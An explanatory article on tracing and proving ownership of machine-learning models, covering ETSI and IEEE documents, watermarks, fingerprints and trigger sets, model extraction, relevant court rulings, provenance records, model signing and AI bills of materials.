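# Tracing, marking and proving ownership of machine-learning models: techniques, tests and security standards

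## What model traceability is and which standards deal with it

Model traceability is the ability to establish where a machine-learning model came from and what has happened to it since. It matters to developers who suspect someone else is using their model, and to users who want to know what went into a model before they rely on it. Several standards bodies have published documents on traceability, which differ considerably in how readers can use them.

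The models in question are mostly neural networks, which consist mostly of numbers called weights. Designers first choose an architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer, such as "cat". The weights within it start out more or less random, so the first answers are worthless. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples with known answers and, after each batch, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The trained weights hold what the network has learned, so anyone who has them and the architecture can run the model without the training data or the engineers.

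Nearly all the expense of a machine-learning model comes from developing it, since copying the finished model only means copying a file. The main document on model traceability, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Traceability of AI Models* (TR 104 032, 2024) from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), sets out the development costs. Developers have to gather large amounts of relevant data, which may be expensive to produce, classified or subject to privacy law. They also have to pay for computing power and for the people who design and tune the model.

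Someone can copy a model even without access to its file. In model extraction, they send many unlabelled inputs to a publicly accessible model, record the outputs, and train a new model on the pairs. According to ETSI, this produces a model of similar quality, and it works even when the inputs come from an unrelated field and the new model has a different architecture.

### Two reasons to trace a model

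ETSI divides traceability by purpose. The first purpose is to protect ownership and fight misuse. A competitor who cannot build a model may extract one to use without paying or to resell, and a paying customer may use a model in ways the licence forbids. Misuse also covers more than stolen models. ETSI's examples include "radioactive data", a method Facebook introduced in 2020 for marking images so that a model trained on them without permission can be detected, and the marking of ChatGPT's output so that a teacher can recognise it in a school assignment.

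The second purpose is to make a model's history trustworthy, chiefly so that other people can reproduce the results. This requires tracking the data, the settings and the training process as well as the model itself. ETSI cites a 2020 paper in *Nature* by McKinney and colleagues, in which an AI system outperformed radiologists at breast cancer screening in specific settings. Outsiders could not check the work, and critics replied that without adequate documentation of the methods and code, the result had lost much of its scientific value.

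In practice, the two purposes differ in whether the person holding the model wants to help. A thief will not hand over documents, so the evidence of ownership has to be in the model or its behaviour, and it has to survive attempts to remove it. A developer who wants to be believed will cooperate, so documents may be enough, provided that nobody has falsified them.

### One classifier, three customers

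Suppose a company trains an image classifier that identifies diseases from photographs of vine leaves. It sells copies to a growers' cooperative, a drone manufacturer and an insurer, under contracts that forbid resale. A year later, an unknown firm releases a cheap app whose diagnoses look similar to the classifier's. The model inside the app is called the suspect model.

The company may have a provenance record, which is documentation kept outside the model of the data, code, people and steps that produced it. For the leaf classifier, this would list the photographs and who labelled them, the version of the training code, the settings, and which customer received which file on which day. It could also include a cryptographic hash of each file, a short value that changes if anyone alters a single bit. The record is good evidence of how the company made its own model, but much weaker evidence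 about the app. If the app's makers shipped the file unchanged, matching hashes would easily show that it is the same file, but a little further training changes the weights and therefore the hash.

A watermark is a secret change to a model's weights or behaviour that stays with the model and lets the owner recognise it later. ETSI describes it as "an unusual change in the model", made on purpose by the creator or legitimate owner during or after training. The company could adjust certain weights to encode a pattern that only a secret key reveals. Or it could train the classifier to give wrong answers to a few dozen secret pictures, so that a photograph of a teapot, for example, is always labelled "downy mildew". Those pictures and their chosen answers form a trigger set. There would be no reason for an honest competitor's classifier to give the same series of wrong answers.

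What the company can learn from a watermark depends on its payload, the message it carries. With a zero-bit watermark, the company can detect only that the mark is present. If all three copies had the same zero-bit mark, the company could show that the app contains its classifier but would not know who leaked it. A multi-bit watermark carries data, such as a customer number. If each copy had a different number, the company could tell whether the app's copy was the one supplied to the cooperative, the drone maker or the insurer. ETSI's classification accordingly lists identifying the owner and identifying the user as separate functions of a watermark, along with verifying that a model is intact.

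Even if the company sold its classifier without marking it, it can still look for a fingerprint, a distinguishing feature that can be read from the model without altering it. Two classifiers trained separately will agree on most leaves but disagree on borderline ones, because each draws the boundary between two diseases slightly differently. The company can collect pictures that lie close to its own model's boundary and check whether the app classifies them the same way. This doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, and it works for copies already in circulation. But three identical copies have identical fingerprints, so the company cannot tell which customer was the source.

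The literature does not use "watermark" and "fingerprint" consistently. ETSI lists "fingerprints" as a type of watermark, and the main method it describes for them changes the model by fine-tuning the classifier. It also mentions methods that only analyse the decision boundary, which are fingerprints in the sense used here. Because the names are unreliable, anyone comparing products should ask whether each technique modifies the model.

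### Checking from inside and from outside

If a court orders the app's makers to hand over their weights, the company can look for the pattern it hid there, which is called white-box verification. Without such an order, it can only send photographs to the app and read the diagnoses, as any user can. This is called black-box verification, and trigger sets are designed for it. Black-box verification can't detect a mark that exists only in the weights, so the choice of mark depends on what access the owner expects to have in a dispute.

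ETSI calls the two settings "full-knowledge" and "zero-knowledge", though it notes that white-box and black-box would serve as well. "Zero-knowledge" is an unfortunate choice because it has a different meaning in cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing beyond its truth. ETSI means only that the person doing the checking has no access to the model's internals. The check may still reveal the whole secret. To demonstrate a trigger set in the ordinary way, for example, the owner shows the secret pictures to whoever is judging the claim. Because verification reveals the watermarks it uses, ETSI advises owners to insert several if they expect to prove ownership more than once. A supplier who advertises "zero-knowledge watermark verification" could mean either thing, so a buyer needs to ask which.

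### What kind of document each one is

It is possible to comply with only some of these documents, so calling them all standards, as people tend to do, is a mistake.

TR 104 032 is an informative technical report, so it describes and recommends but sets no requirements. ETSI marks requirements with the word "shall", and the report's list of the verb forms it uses includes "should", "may", "can" and "cannot" but not "shall". The clause for definitions of terms contains only the word "Void", so the account of a watermark quoted above comes from the running text and is not a formal definition. Two clauses, one for each purpose, take up most of the report's 29 pages. The clause on ownership covers legal rights, theft prevention, watermarking, the detection of misused training data, and attacks on watermarks. The clause on trustworthiness covers provenance, the reproducibility of training, and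 the tracing of data, processing and outputs.

ETSI's report TR 104 032 includes a list of "requirements" for efficient watermarking, which it calls "preliminary". They are too vague to certify a product against, so a claim that a product "complies with TR 104 032" has no definite meaning. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible, set out the tests for a proper ETSI requirement in *Current and Future Activities of ETSI TC SAI (Securing Artificial Intelligence)* (2024). Among other things, it must be unambiguous, and there must be a clear way to demonstrate that a product meets it. The first item on the report's list, fidelity, is that the network's accuracy "should not be significantly degraded", but ETSI gives no figure for what counts as significant. Elsewhere, the report describes one type of watermark that can reduce accuracy by up to 20%, and ETSI does not say whether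 that would fail the requirement.

EN 304 223, by contrast, is a European Standard with "shall" provisions that covers the cybersecurity of AI models and systems in general. Mueck (2026), in *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data*, counts 13 core principles, divided into 72 trackable principles across five phases of a system's life. An assessor can record whether a supplier has met each one.

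A European Standard is not a law, but some standards carry legal weight in the European Union. Once the Official Journal lists a "harmonised" standard, authorities presume that a product meeting it also meets the legislation it supports. Mueck, who chairs ETSI's board, presents EN 304 223 as an example of ETSI's work on documents for worldwide use, which is separate from its work on harmonised standards. *A view from ETSI TC SAI* (Cadzow, 2025) also notes that ETSI had not been invited to answer the EU's request for standards under its AI Act. Suppliers therefore cannot assume that meeting EN 304 223 satisfies any of that act's requirements.

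A test method specifies how to measure something, so that two laboratories examining the same watermark get comparable results, but it need not define what result is good enough. MPAI (Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence), an international non-profit standards organisation, developed the test methods for this field, and the engineering association IEEE has adopted two of its specifications. The earlier is IEEE 3304-2023, which, according to IEEE's summary, covers how much inserting a watermark harms the network's performance, whether a detector finds the mark and a decoder recovers the payload, and how much computation all this takes.

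The later adoption, IEEE 3309-2026, has a wider scope. IEEE (2026) replaces "watermark" with "traceability data" and adds a "matcher" to the detector and decoder, which allows it to cover fingerprints too. It also puts first whether the tracing still works after someone has modified the network, which is the question that matters most in a dispute. Neither summary mentions a minimum score. The vine-leaf company therefore has to ask for the scores, because a supplier can truthfully report having tested a watermark by the IEEE method even if the result was poor.

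### How the documents followed one another

ETSI's work began in an industry specification group, which is less formal than a technical committee. The group's founding text was ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020), which carries a disclaimer that it represents the views of the participating members and not necessarily those of ETSI's full membership. ETSI's traceability report, TR 104 032, takes the threats of reverse engineering and misuse from that text. ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) Activity Report 2023* records that the group handed its programme, including the unfinished traceability report, to a new technical committee, TC SAI, in December 2023. One reason for the change was that a technical committee can contribute directly when the EU asks for standards. TC SAI published the traceability report two months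 later.

| Published | Document | Kind | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | ETSI GR SAI 004 | Group report | Threats to AI systems |
| February 2024 | ETSI TR 104 032 | Informative technical report | Traceability of models |
| February 2024 | IEEE 3304-2023 | Test method | Watermarks |
| April 2025 | ETSI TS 104 223 | Technical specification | Baseline cybersecurity of AI |
| December 2025 | ETSI EN 304 223 | European Standard | The same, as successor to TS 104 223 |
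| February 2026 | MPAI NNW-TEC V1.0 | Specification, issued for comment | Assessment of particular tracing technologies |
| 24 June 2026 | IEEE 3309-2026 | Test method | Watermarks and other traceability data |

Some of these dates cause confusion. IEEE approved its first standard in November 2023, which is why the standard's number includes 2023, but published it in February 2024. ETSI's EN 304 223 is dated December 2025, but ETSI announced it on 14 January 2026.

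MPAI's specification of February 2026 applies the test methods. MPAI (2026) describes it as an assessment of specific technologies for imperceptibility, robustness and use of computing resources, and invited comments until 13 April. The specification relies on version 1.1 of MPAI's traceability methods, whereas the title of IEEE 3309-2026 refers to version 1, so anyone quoting a result should state which version it is based on.

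ETSI does not appear to have revised TR 104 032. The document's history shows only one version. The list of the committee's deliverables in iTeh Standards' *SAI* includes the report once, under its original work-item code, while several nearby entries have ETSI's revision codes. None of the six active items that Cadzow listed in May 2025 was new work on traceability. The closest later work is TR 104 159, a report on harm from generative AI, which ETSI announced as dealing with copyright and intellectual property among other concerns.

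The lack of a revision matters because the report was already somewhat dated when it came out. The newest research it cites is from 2022, it describes ChatGPT as "recently released", and the black-box watermarks it covers had been tried on image classifiers. It suits the vine-leaf company rather well. A company selling a large language model will find the vocabulary useful, but the report lacks most of the relevant experiments.

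## Deciding what has to be proved, against whom and under which right

The vine-leaf company has to decide what it is accusing the app's makers of. "They stole our model" could mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be useless for another. It has to decide early, because some evidence will exist only if the company marked the copies before selling them.

### Five claims and four ways of taking a model

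Most disputes about a model's origin come down to one or more of these claims:

- This file is unaltered.
- This model descends from mine.
- Someone trained this model on my model's answers.
- This customer leaked it.
- I made it first.

The claim that a file is unaltered often doesn't involve theft. The growers' cooperative may want to know that the classifier it downloaded is the one the company released, which it can check by comparing the file's hash with the one the company published. A watermark can also show this, but it should then break when anyone changes the weights. An ownership mark should survive such changes, so the same mark can't serve both purposes.

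A claim of descent fits when someone copied the weights. The app's makers might have got the file from an employee of the cooperative, intercepted it on its way to a device, or read the weights from the device's memory bus. ETSI lists the last two as risks. They may then have fine-tuned the copy by training it a little further on their own photographs. Either way, the app's weights started out as the company's, so there may be evidence both inside the model and in its behaviour. The company must also rule out a common ancestor, because developers often adapt a public network, and two honest firms that started from the same one could end up with similar weights.

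If the app's makers used extraction, they never had the company's weights. A pattern hidden in those weights would not be in the app, and a court order to hand over the app's weights would help the company little. The copy can inherit only what shows in the model's answers, so the company needs a mark or fingerprint that appears in those answers and survives extraction.

If each customer's copy has its own payload, the company can tell which copy leaked but not who leaked it, since someone could have stolen the cooperative's copy from its server. A contract can still make each customer responsible for keeping its copy safe.

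A customer can also break its licence without passing the model to anyone. Suppose the insurer licensed the classifier to assess claims and now sells diagnoses to farmers. A watermark helps only if the insurer denies that the service runs on the company's model. Otherwise, the dispute is about what the licence allows and what the insurer did, and the contract and usage records are better evidence of both.

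When both sides claim to own the model, it matters who had it first. A watermark links a model to whoever holds the secret, but it has no reliable date, and the other side may forge a proof of its own. The company needs dated evidence kept outside the model, such as a provenance record deposited with a third party before the first sale.

### What each right covers

Proving that someone copied a model achieves little unless a law or contract forbids the copying. ETSI compares four legal rights. Copyright protects creative expression against copying. A patent protects a technical invention, even against people who invent it independently, but the application is expensive, takes years and may fail. The European Union's database right protects a substantial investment in collecting data. Trade-secret law protects information that its owner has taken adequate measures to keep secret, and requires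 no registration.

| Part of the system | Patent | Copyright | Database right | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Possible | Unlikely, unless the choices were creative | No | Yes |
| Training set | Unlikely | Only for creative labels or a creative selection | Yes | Yes |
| Training parameters | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless the choices were creative | No | Yes |
| Weights (ETSI's "model") | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless something creative went into them | Unlikely | Yes |
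| Software | Yes, as part of a trained system for a real-world task | Yes, but not for what the software does | No | Yes |

"Training parameters" here means the settings that control training, such as how much each step changes the weights. In the court rulings discussed below, "parameters" means the weights themselves.

Patents are a poor fit because most innovation in model architectures is in software, and courts in Europe and the United States expect a patentable system to perform a real-world task, such as steering a car. A complete system for classifying vine diseases might qualify, but its weights alone probably would not.

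Copyright depends on creativity. ETSI suggests that labels such as "beautiful" and "ugly" might qualify, but that "cat" and "dog" probably would not because they are factual. The names of vine diseases are factual too. Training parameters may qualify if an engineer chose them creatively, but perhaps not if a program found them by trying every option. ETSI applies the same test to the trained model, whose weights seem unlikely to qualify because an algorithm sets them. The software is easier to protect, but a rival can write new code that does the same thing.

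If the company's main place of business is in the EU, the database right would cover its labelled photographs. The right would not help against an infringer outside the EU, and it probably does not extend to the weights.

Trade secrecy is the only right with a "yes" for every part of the system, which largely explains why ETSI found it the most common approach. However, it gives no protection against a rival who develops the same thing independently. Confidentiality agreements also don't bind someone who buys a product legitimately and learns its secrets by reverse engineering, which is a problem for anyone who ships weights inside a phone app. ETSI also reports a scholar's view that extending patents to algorithms, models and their datasets would be more promising, partly because patents would make it clearer which systems exist.

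ETSI found it unclear how copyright and database law apply to model extraction, because the copyist takes only the model's outputs and uses them to label different data. ETSI's legal comparison is more useful for identifying the legal questions than for settling them, because it draws mainly on a 2022 white paper from the chip maker NXP and, as ETSI warned, there was little case law.

### The comic-effect case

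A Chinese dispute has since led to a ruling on copied weights. In June 2020, Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, launched an effect that turns a live selfie into a comic character. Douyin had trained the underlying model on characters drawn by artists and matching images of real people. Seven weeks later, Yiruike launched a very similar effect in its B612 app. Douyin sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition, asking for more than 5 million yuan.

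Douyin won on unfair competition alone. The trial court awarded it 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, and the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment on 31 March 2025. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court protected the model's architecture and parameters under Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, not copyright law.

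*科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook of technology disputes from Beijing's office for the rule of law (中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室), gives the fullest account of the evidence. Yiruike had had the opportunity to access Douyin's effect. Experts compared the two models' outputs and internals. The comic faces matched in overall style and in small details, including their flaws. The models also had highly similar structures, image resolutions, activation functions (the formulas that networks apply between layers) and data in their convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns. Yiruike replied that it had commissioned an outside developer, who had built the model independently. The judge explained that Yiruike would have to prove this, but it never produced adequate records of the development, training or tuning.

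The appeal court concluded that Yiruike had very probably used Douyin's structure and parameters directly. None of the evidence in the casebook is a watermark. The shared flaws were a sort of accidental fingerprint, since two independently trained models are unlikely to go wrong in the same places. But the experts could also compare the models' internals, so the case doesn't show that similar outputs alone would have been enough.

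China's Supreme People's Court gave the ruling more weight in September 2025 by including it in a set of model cases, which are meant to make courts apply the law consistently. According to National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), the appeal court relied on Douyin's investment in the model and the advantage the model gave it. The court also found that the two effects competed for the same users and that Yiruike's had drawn some of them away. Douyin therefore had to show more than copying, and an owner whose model turns up in an unrelated market may find it harder to win.

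The Beijing casebook also warns against treating unfair-competition law as a solution to every problem raised by new technology. It says courts should accept similarity that results from public research, lawful improvement or a real difference in function.

### Trade secrets in recent cases

Trade-secret law helped another Chinese developer even without a direct match between the two sides' code. 吴 and 郑 (2026), in *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护*, a note from the law firm Han Kun, describe a Supreme People's Court judgment of 25 December 2025. The developer made a product that reads out the text a fingertip is pointing to. It claimed its training code and nearly a million labelled images as secrets, which it had protected with confidentiality agreements and access controls. Its chief technology officer left to found a competitor, and three core researchers followed.

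The developer took 17 months to build its system, while the competitor supplied a working equivalent less than two months after it was founded. The competitor said it had started from open-source code. The court replied that the hard part was combining such code into an initial model and then training it on large amounts of data. Because the defendants had had access and the product did the same job, the court shifted the burden of proof to them. They could not document their development process or a lawful source for their training data, and they lost the case.

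This is encouraging for owners, but the secrets in that case were code and images, not weights. China's trade-secret provisions, in force since 1 June 2026, list algorithms, data, computer programs and code as technical information. 吴 and 郑 also report an earlier Shenzhen ruling that a particular selection and ranking of public models can be a secret. They advise developers to keep records of model selection, tests and parameter changes. These records would also protect an honest developer against a false accusation.

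Use was harder to prove in a United States case, xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI, which a federal judge in California dismissed in June 2026 without permission to amend it again. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that even if an employee took source code, nobody may be able to tell whether it contributed to a rival's model without deep access to that rival's weights, data and development history. A watermark in xAI's models would not have helped, because the dispute was about what employees took and not about a copied model.

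Extraction raises a different problem under American trade secret law. According to Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, the federal definition covers information that has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out, and that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. A company can plausibly claim that weights on a locked server meet this definition. The claim is harder to make for the model's answers, which every customer receives, so the company would have to argue that collecting a great many answers amounts to taking the secret behind them.

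Owners can also lose secrecy by publishing their material. A Chinese company collected 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech, and another firm offered 200 hours of it for download. The courts ultimately held that those 200 hours were not a trade secret, because the company had published a way to download them and the training method on its website. The company still won 100,000 yuan in damages for unfair competition, according to the Beijing casebook.

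California requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post documentation about their training data. Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, report that a court denied xAI a preliminary injunction against enforcement of that law. Developers who treat their training data as a secret need to check how much they must reveal.

### Whom the owner can pursue

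Despite these limits, trade secret claims remain popular with litigants. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute this to fierce competition for engineers and the scarcity of other protection. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* argues that weights fit neither copyright nor trade-secret law well and that contracts are the last real defence. That seems too strong for weights that stay on the owner's servers, but more plausible for weights given to customers.

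An advantage of contracts is that the owner can write the prohibition it needs, such as a ban on training other models on the answers. In March 2026, a California federal court removed one possible obstacle to contract claims when it ruled that federal copyright law did not pre-empt Reddit's state contract and tort claims against Anthropic over AI training (Crowell & Moring, *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims Not*, 2026). The court sent the case back to a state court without deciding whether Anthropic had broken a contract.

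A contract generally binds only its parties. The vine-leaf company could sue the cooperative for leaking the classifier, but the app's makers never signed the licence. The company would need a trade-secret or unfair-competition claim against them, unless they had extracted the model through a service whose terms they accepted. It should therefore plan to gather evidence connecting the app to its classifier, and separate evidence connecting the leaked copy to a customer.

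### What a watermark should achieve

If the company decides to insert a watermark, ETSI's seven preliminary requirements are a useful checklist:

- **Fidelity:** the network stays about as accurate as it was.
- **Reliability:** the check rarely misses a mark that is present.
- **Robustness:** the mark survives changes such as fine-tuning, pruning (removing less important weights) and the insertion of another watermark.
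- **Integrity:** the check rarely produces a false positive, meaning that it attributes an unrelated model to the claimant.
- **Non-repudiation:** the mark has a clear link to its owner, for example through a cryptographic key, which nobody can successfully dispute or counterfeit.
- **Capacity:** the owner can prove the mark several times.
- **Efficiency:** inserting and checking the mark add negligible computation and communication.

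"Integrity" here is unrelated to whether a file has been altered. "Capacity" means the number of possible checks, although ETSI also uses the word for the amount of data in a payload.

It's hard to meet all seven requirements at once. Suppose the classifier distinguishes ten diseases, and the company's trigger set has 20 unrelated pictures with randomly chosen labels. An unrelated classifier would give the chosen label about one time in ten, matching about two of the 20 by chance. The company has to decide how many matches count as proof. If it requires all 20, false positives are practically impossible, but it will miss a copy that lost a few of the responses during fine-tuning. With a threshold of ten, an unrelated classifier would pass about seven times in a million. With a threshold of five, it would pass about 4% of the time, so a search through 1,000 unrelated apps would wrongly flag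 about 40. A lower threshold improves reliability and robustness but weakens integrity.

These figures assume that chance matches are independent. If all 20 pictures were labelled "downy mildew", a classifier that gave that label to every strange picture would match the whole set. The company would need to test its trigger set on classifiers it knows are unrelated to its own.

A larger trigger set would make the test more accurate. The company would also need one to prove ownership repeatedly, because each demonstration uses up its pictures. Five demonstrations with 20 pictures each would take 100. But every picture teaches the network an answer that is wrong for its real task, and ETSI expects a large number of such marks to harm performance, so capacity conflicts with fidelity.

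Robustness can also conflict with fidelity. Pictures of teapots should barely affect how the network classifies leaves, because they are so unlike its training data. But ETSI notes that this difference also makes such marks particularly vulnerable to removal and the pictures easy to pick out from ordinary queries. A mark tied to the real task is harder to remove, but the 20% loss of accuracy mentioned earlier comes from a watermark of that kind. Non-repudiation adds computation and communication, because it relies on cryptographic keys and verification protocols.

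Which requirement to relax depends on the claim. A company preparing for one lawsuit can manage with little capacity, whereas one that screens thousands of apps needs a very low false-positive rate and a check that uses few resources. The table lists the techniques worth considering for each claim, according to what the person checking can examine.

| Claim | Access | Candidate techniques |
|---|---|---|
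| This file is unaltered | The file | Hash or digital signature; a watermark designed to break when the weights change |
| This file is unaltered | Queries only | Repeating stored test inputs, which can reveal a change but can't rule one out |
| This model descends from mine | Weights | Watermark in the weights; direct comparison of weights and architecture |
| This model descends from mine | Queries only | Trigger set; fingerprint from borderline inputs |
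| Someone trained this model on my model's answers | Queries only | Marked answers that leave a trace in the copy; a fingerprint that survives extraction |
| Someone trained this model on my model's answers | Weights and development records | The same tests of behaviour, plus the suspect's training data and logs |
| This customer leaked it | Weights | Multi-bit watermark with a different payload in each copy |
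| This customer leaked it | Queries only | A different trigger set for each customer |
| I made it first | Dated records, plus either kind of access | Provenance record deposited early; a commitment (a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it) to the watermark's secret |

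## Recording and signing a model's origin

Evidence held outside the model can support two of the claims above: that a file is unaltered, and that its developer made it first. Preparing this evidence is mostly ordinary record-keeping, with some cryptography so that nobody can change the record or the files unnoticed.

### What to log

ETSI spreads its advice on provenance records over several clauses. In the order in which a developer would do the work, it amounts to this:

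1. For each dataset, log who produced it and when, its location, its contents and quality, and every cleaning or conversion step.
2. For each later stage, log what went in and what came out.
3. For training, log the version of the code, the settings and any values the program chose at random, such as the starting weights.
4. For the environment, log the operating system and software versions. If several machines share the training, log which machine did what and how data moved between them.
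5. For a model that started from another model, log the exact version of the parent.

ETSI calls for recording a model's parent models because the model can inherit their defects. The record also helps in an ownership dispute, where the company has to rule out that the two models share an ancestor.

Software should log the training process as it happens, because engineers find it very hard to remember all the details, as the developers of ModelDB, a 2016 system for managing models, observed in work cited by ETSI. When several organisations train a model together, ETSI suggests that one coordinating machine should instruct the others on what to log. More detail isn't always better, because annotating every photograph in a large collection produces a lot of metadata to store.

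### The record as a graph

A shared vocabulary makes records easier to exchange. W3C, the standards body for the web, published one called PROV in 2013. It has three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a model file. An activity, such as training, produces or changes entities. An agent is whoever is responsible, such as a company.

Suppose the vine-leaf company trains its classifier and later fine-tunes it on photographs from Portugal. The drone manufacturer then quantises the fine-tuned version, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a small chip. In PROV, the core of the record looks like this:

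```
base model        --wasGeneratedBy-->  training     --wasAssociatedWith-->  vine-leaf company
    ^
    |  wasDerivedFrom
    |
fine-tuned model  --wasGeneratedBy-->  fine-tuning  --wasAssociatedWith-->  vine-leaf company
    ^
    |  wasDerivedFrom
    |
quantised model   --wasGeneratedBy-->  quantising   --wasAssociatedWith-->  drone manufacturer
```

Each activity also has "used" links to its inputs. Fine-tuning used the base model, the Portuguese photographs and the training code, while quantising used the fine-tuned model and a conversion program. A "wasAttributedTo" link can connect each model directly to the company responsible for it.

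The arrows point backwards in time, so someone holding the quantised file can follow them to the original photographs. If the company discovers that a botanist mislabelled 500 of those photographs, it can follow the arrows in reverse to find every model that needs correcting, including the one on the drones.

### Hashing and signing the files

The record has to identify exact files, because "the fine-tuned model" could refer to any of several versions. It can do this by listing each file's hash. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Computers store the letters "b" and "c" as patterns that differ by one bit, but their SHA-256 hashes are very different, beginning 3e23e816 and 2e7d2c03 respectively.

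Flipping the last bit of one 32-bit weight in a large model changes that weight by about a ten-millionth of its value. This would almost certainly not affect the model's diagnoses, but it would change about half the bits of the file's hash. A hash therefore shows that a file has changed but not whether the change matters.

EN 304 223 requires developers to release hashes of the model components they share. A hash on a download page can reveal accidental damage, but an attacker who can replace the model there can probably replace the hash too. Publishers can guard against this with a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can make and anyone with the matching public key can check.

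OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, maintains a format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain, one signature covers a whole release. The procedure has five steps:

1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the release, including the weights and the configuration files.
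2. It writes a manifest, which pairs the path of each file with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key and saves the signature as a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. After downloading the release, the user's software checks the signature on the manifest with the public key.
5. It hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

If an attacker flips one bit in the weights, the signature on the manifest is still valid, but the weights no longer match their listed hash and step 5 fails. If the attacker also corrects the hash in the manifest, step 4 fails.

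Users still need to know whose key to trust. OMS works with plain keys, company certificates and Sigstore, a service that lets people sign with an existing online account. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate linking the signature to that account. The user has to specify which account should have signed the model, because anyone can produce a valid signature for their own model.

### Who signs and who checks

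The chip maker NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that automatically signed models with the uploader's identity at upload. The developers of the signing software still classed it as alpha in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

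A signature added at upload can't show whether someone swapped the model earlier. OpenSSF is therefore right to recommend that developers sign the model during training, and that people check the signature at upload, at deployment and whenever they build another model on it.

Signature checking is less developed than signing. Kliukovkin found in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) that operators still had to set up signature checks manually when putting a model into service. The widely used platform Kubernetes runs automatic security checks before a server starts, but the server often downloads its model afterwards, in which case those checks don't examine the weights.

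Checking a model's hash during the download takes too little time to justify skipping it. Kliukovkin found that hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. Signing a model repeatedly during development may be a bigger problem. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that current signing methods are too slow to use at every stage for models of a terabyte or more, since each change requires new hashes and a new signature.

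Publishers also need to sign everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examines an attack through templates and other auxiliary files, which publishers commonly leave unsigned. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would block the attack.

### The signed model may not be the one people run

People who run language models on their own computers often use a quantised file made by a third party. The original developer's signature does not cover that file. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) tested whether an outsider could repeat the quantisation and get an identical file. They examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. GGUF is a popular format for quantised models.

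None of the 198 models came with a record of the build environment, such as the compiler and the type of processor. This is partly because GGUF has no field for it, but the descriptions published with the models didn't include it either. Only 19 of the descriptions named the release of the conversion software.

These details affect the weights themselves. When a program multiplies two numbers and adds a third, some builds combine the two operations and round once at the end, while others round after each operation. This tiny difference can change the scale that the software chooses for a block of weights, which changes the stored values. Turning off the combined operation made the results identical across the two kinds of computer in the main comparison, and it had no measurable effect on quality in a test on one model.

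Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate eight files from four repositories whose publisher disclosed more than most. Using only the published descriptions and the inputs named in them, they could reproduce one. After they added the compiler setting and a list of the precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. They could not reproduce the eighth, which came from an older software release.

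They had less success with the calibration file, which the conversion software uses to determine which weights matter most. When they recalculated one from the same text, the values differed slightly, and using it changed 141 of the 335 parts of the quantised model. The record therefore has to include the calibration file itself, not just a description of how to make it.

The trial was small and relied on one publisher, so it doesn't show how many files outsiders could reproduce in general, but it does reveal a gap in the drone manufacturer's entry in the graph above. The manufacturer could sign its quantised model, but the signature would only prove that the file came from the manufacturer, not that the conversion was faithful. Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantises a model should sign a list of all the inputs, so that others can repeat the conversion and publish the result. Repeating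 it would expose a dishonest conversion, but not an original model designed to misbehave once quantised.

### Component lists and content credentials

A file manifest doesn't list what went into a model. For ordinary software, suppliers list the components in a machine-readable software bill of materials (SBOM). The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now both cover AI.

CycloneDX is a bill of materials format from OWASP, a software security foundation. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) is the second edition of the formal standard, ECMA-424. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) explains how to list a model's producer, exact version, datasets and training environment. Each quantised file can have its own entry, so it isn't confused with the original.

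OWASP CycloneDX's *cyclonedx v2.0 coming soon* announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. Each claim in that version will include its evidence and the name of whoever made it, so a supplier and an auditor can record conflicting conclusions in the same document.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the open international project that developed SPDX's AI extension. The project's participants do not present SPDX as the definitive solution and call CycloneDX a credible alternative, so a buyer may receive either format.

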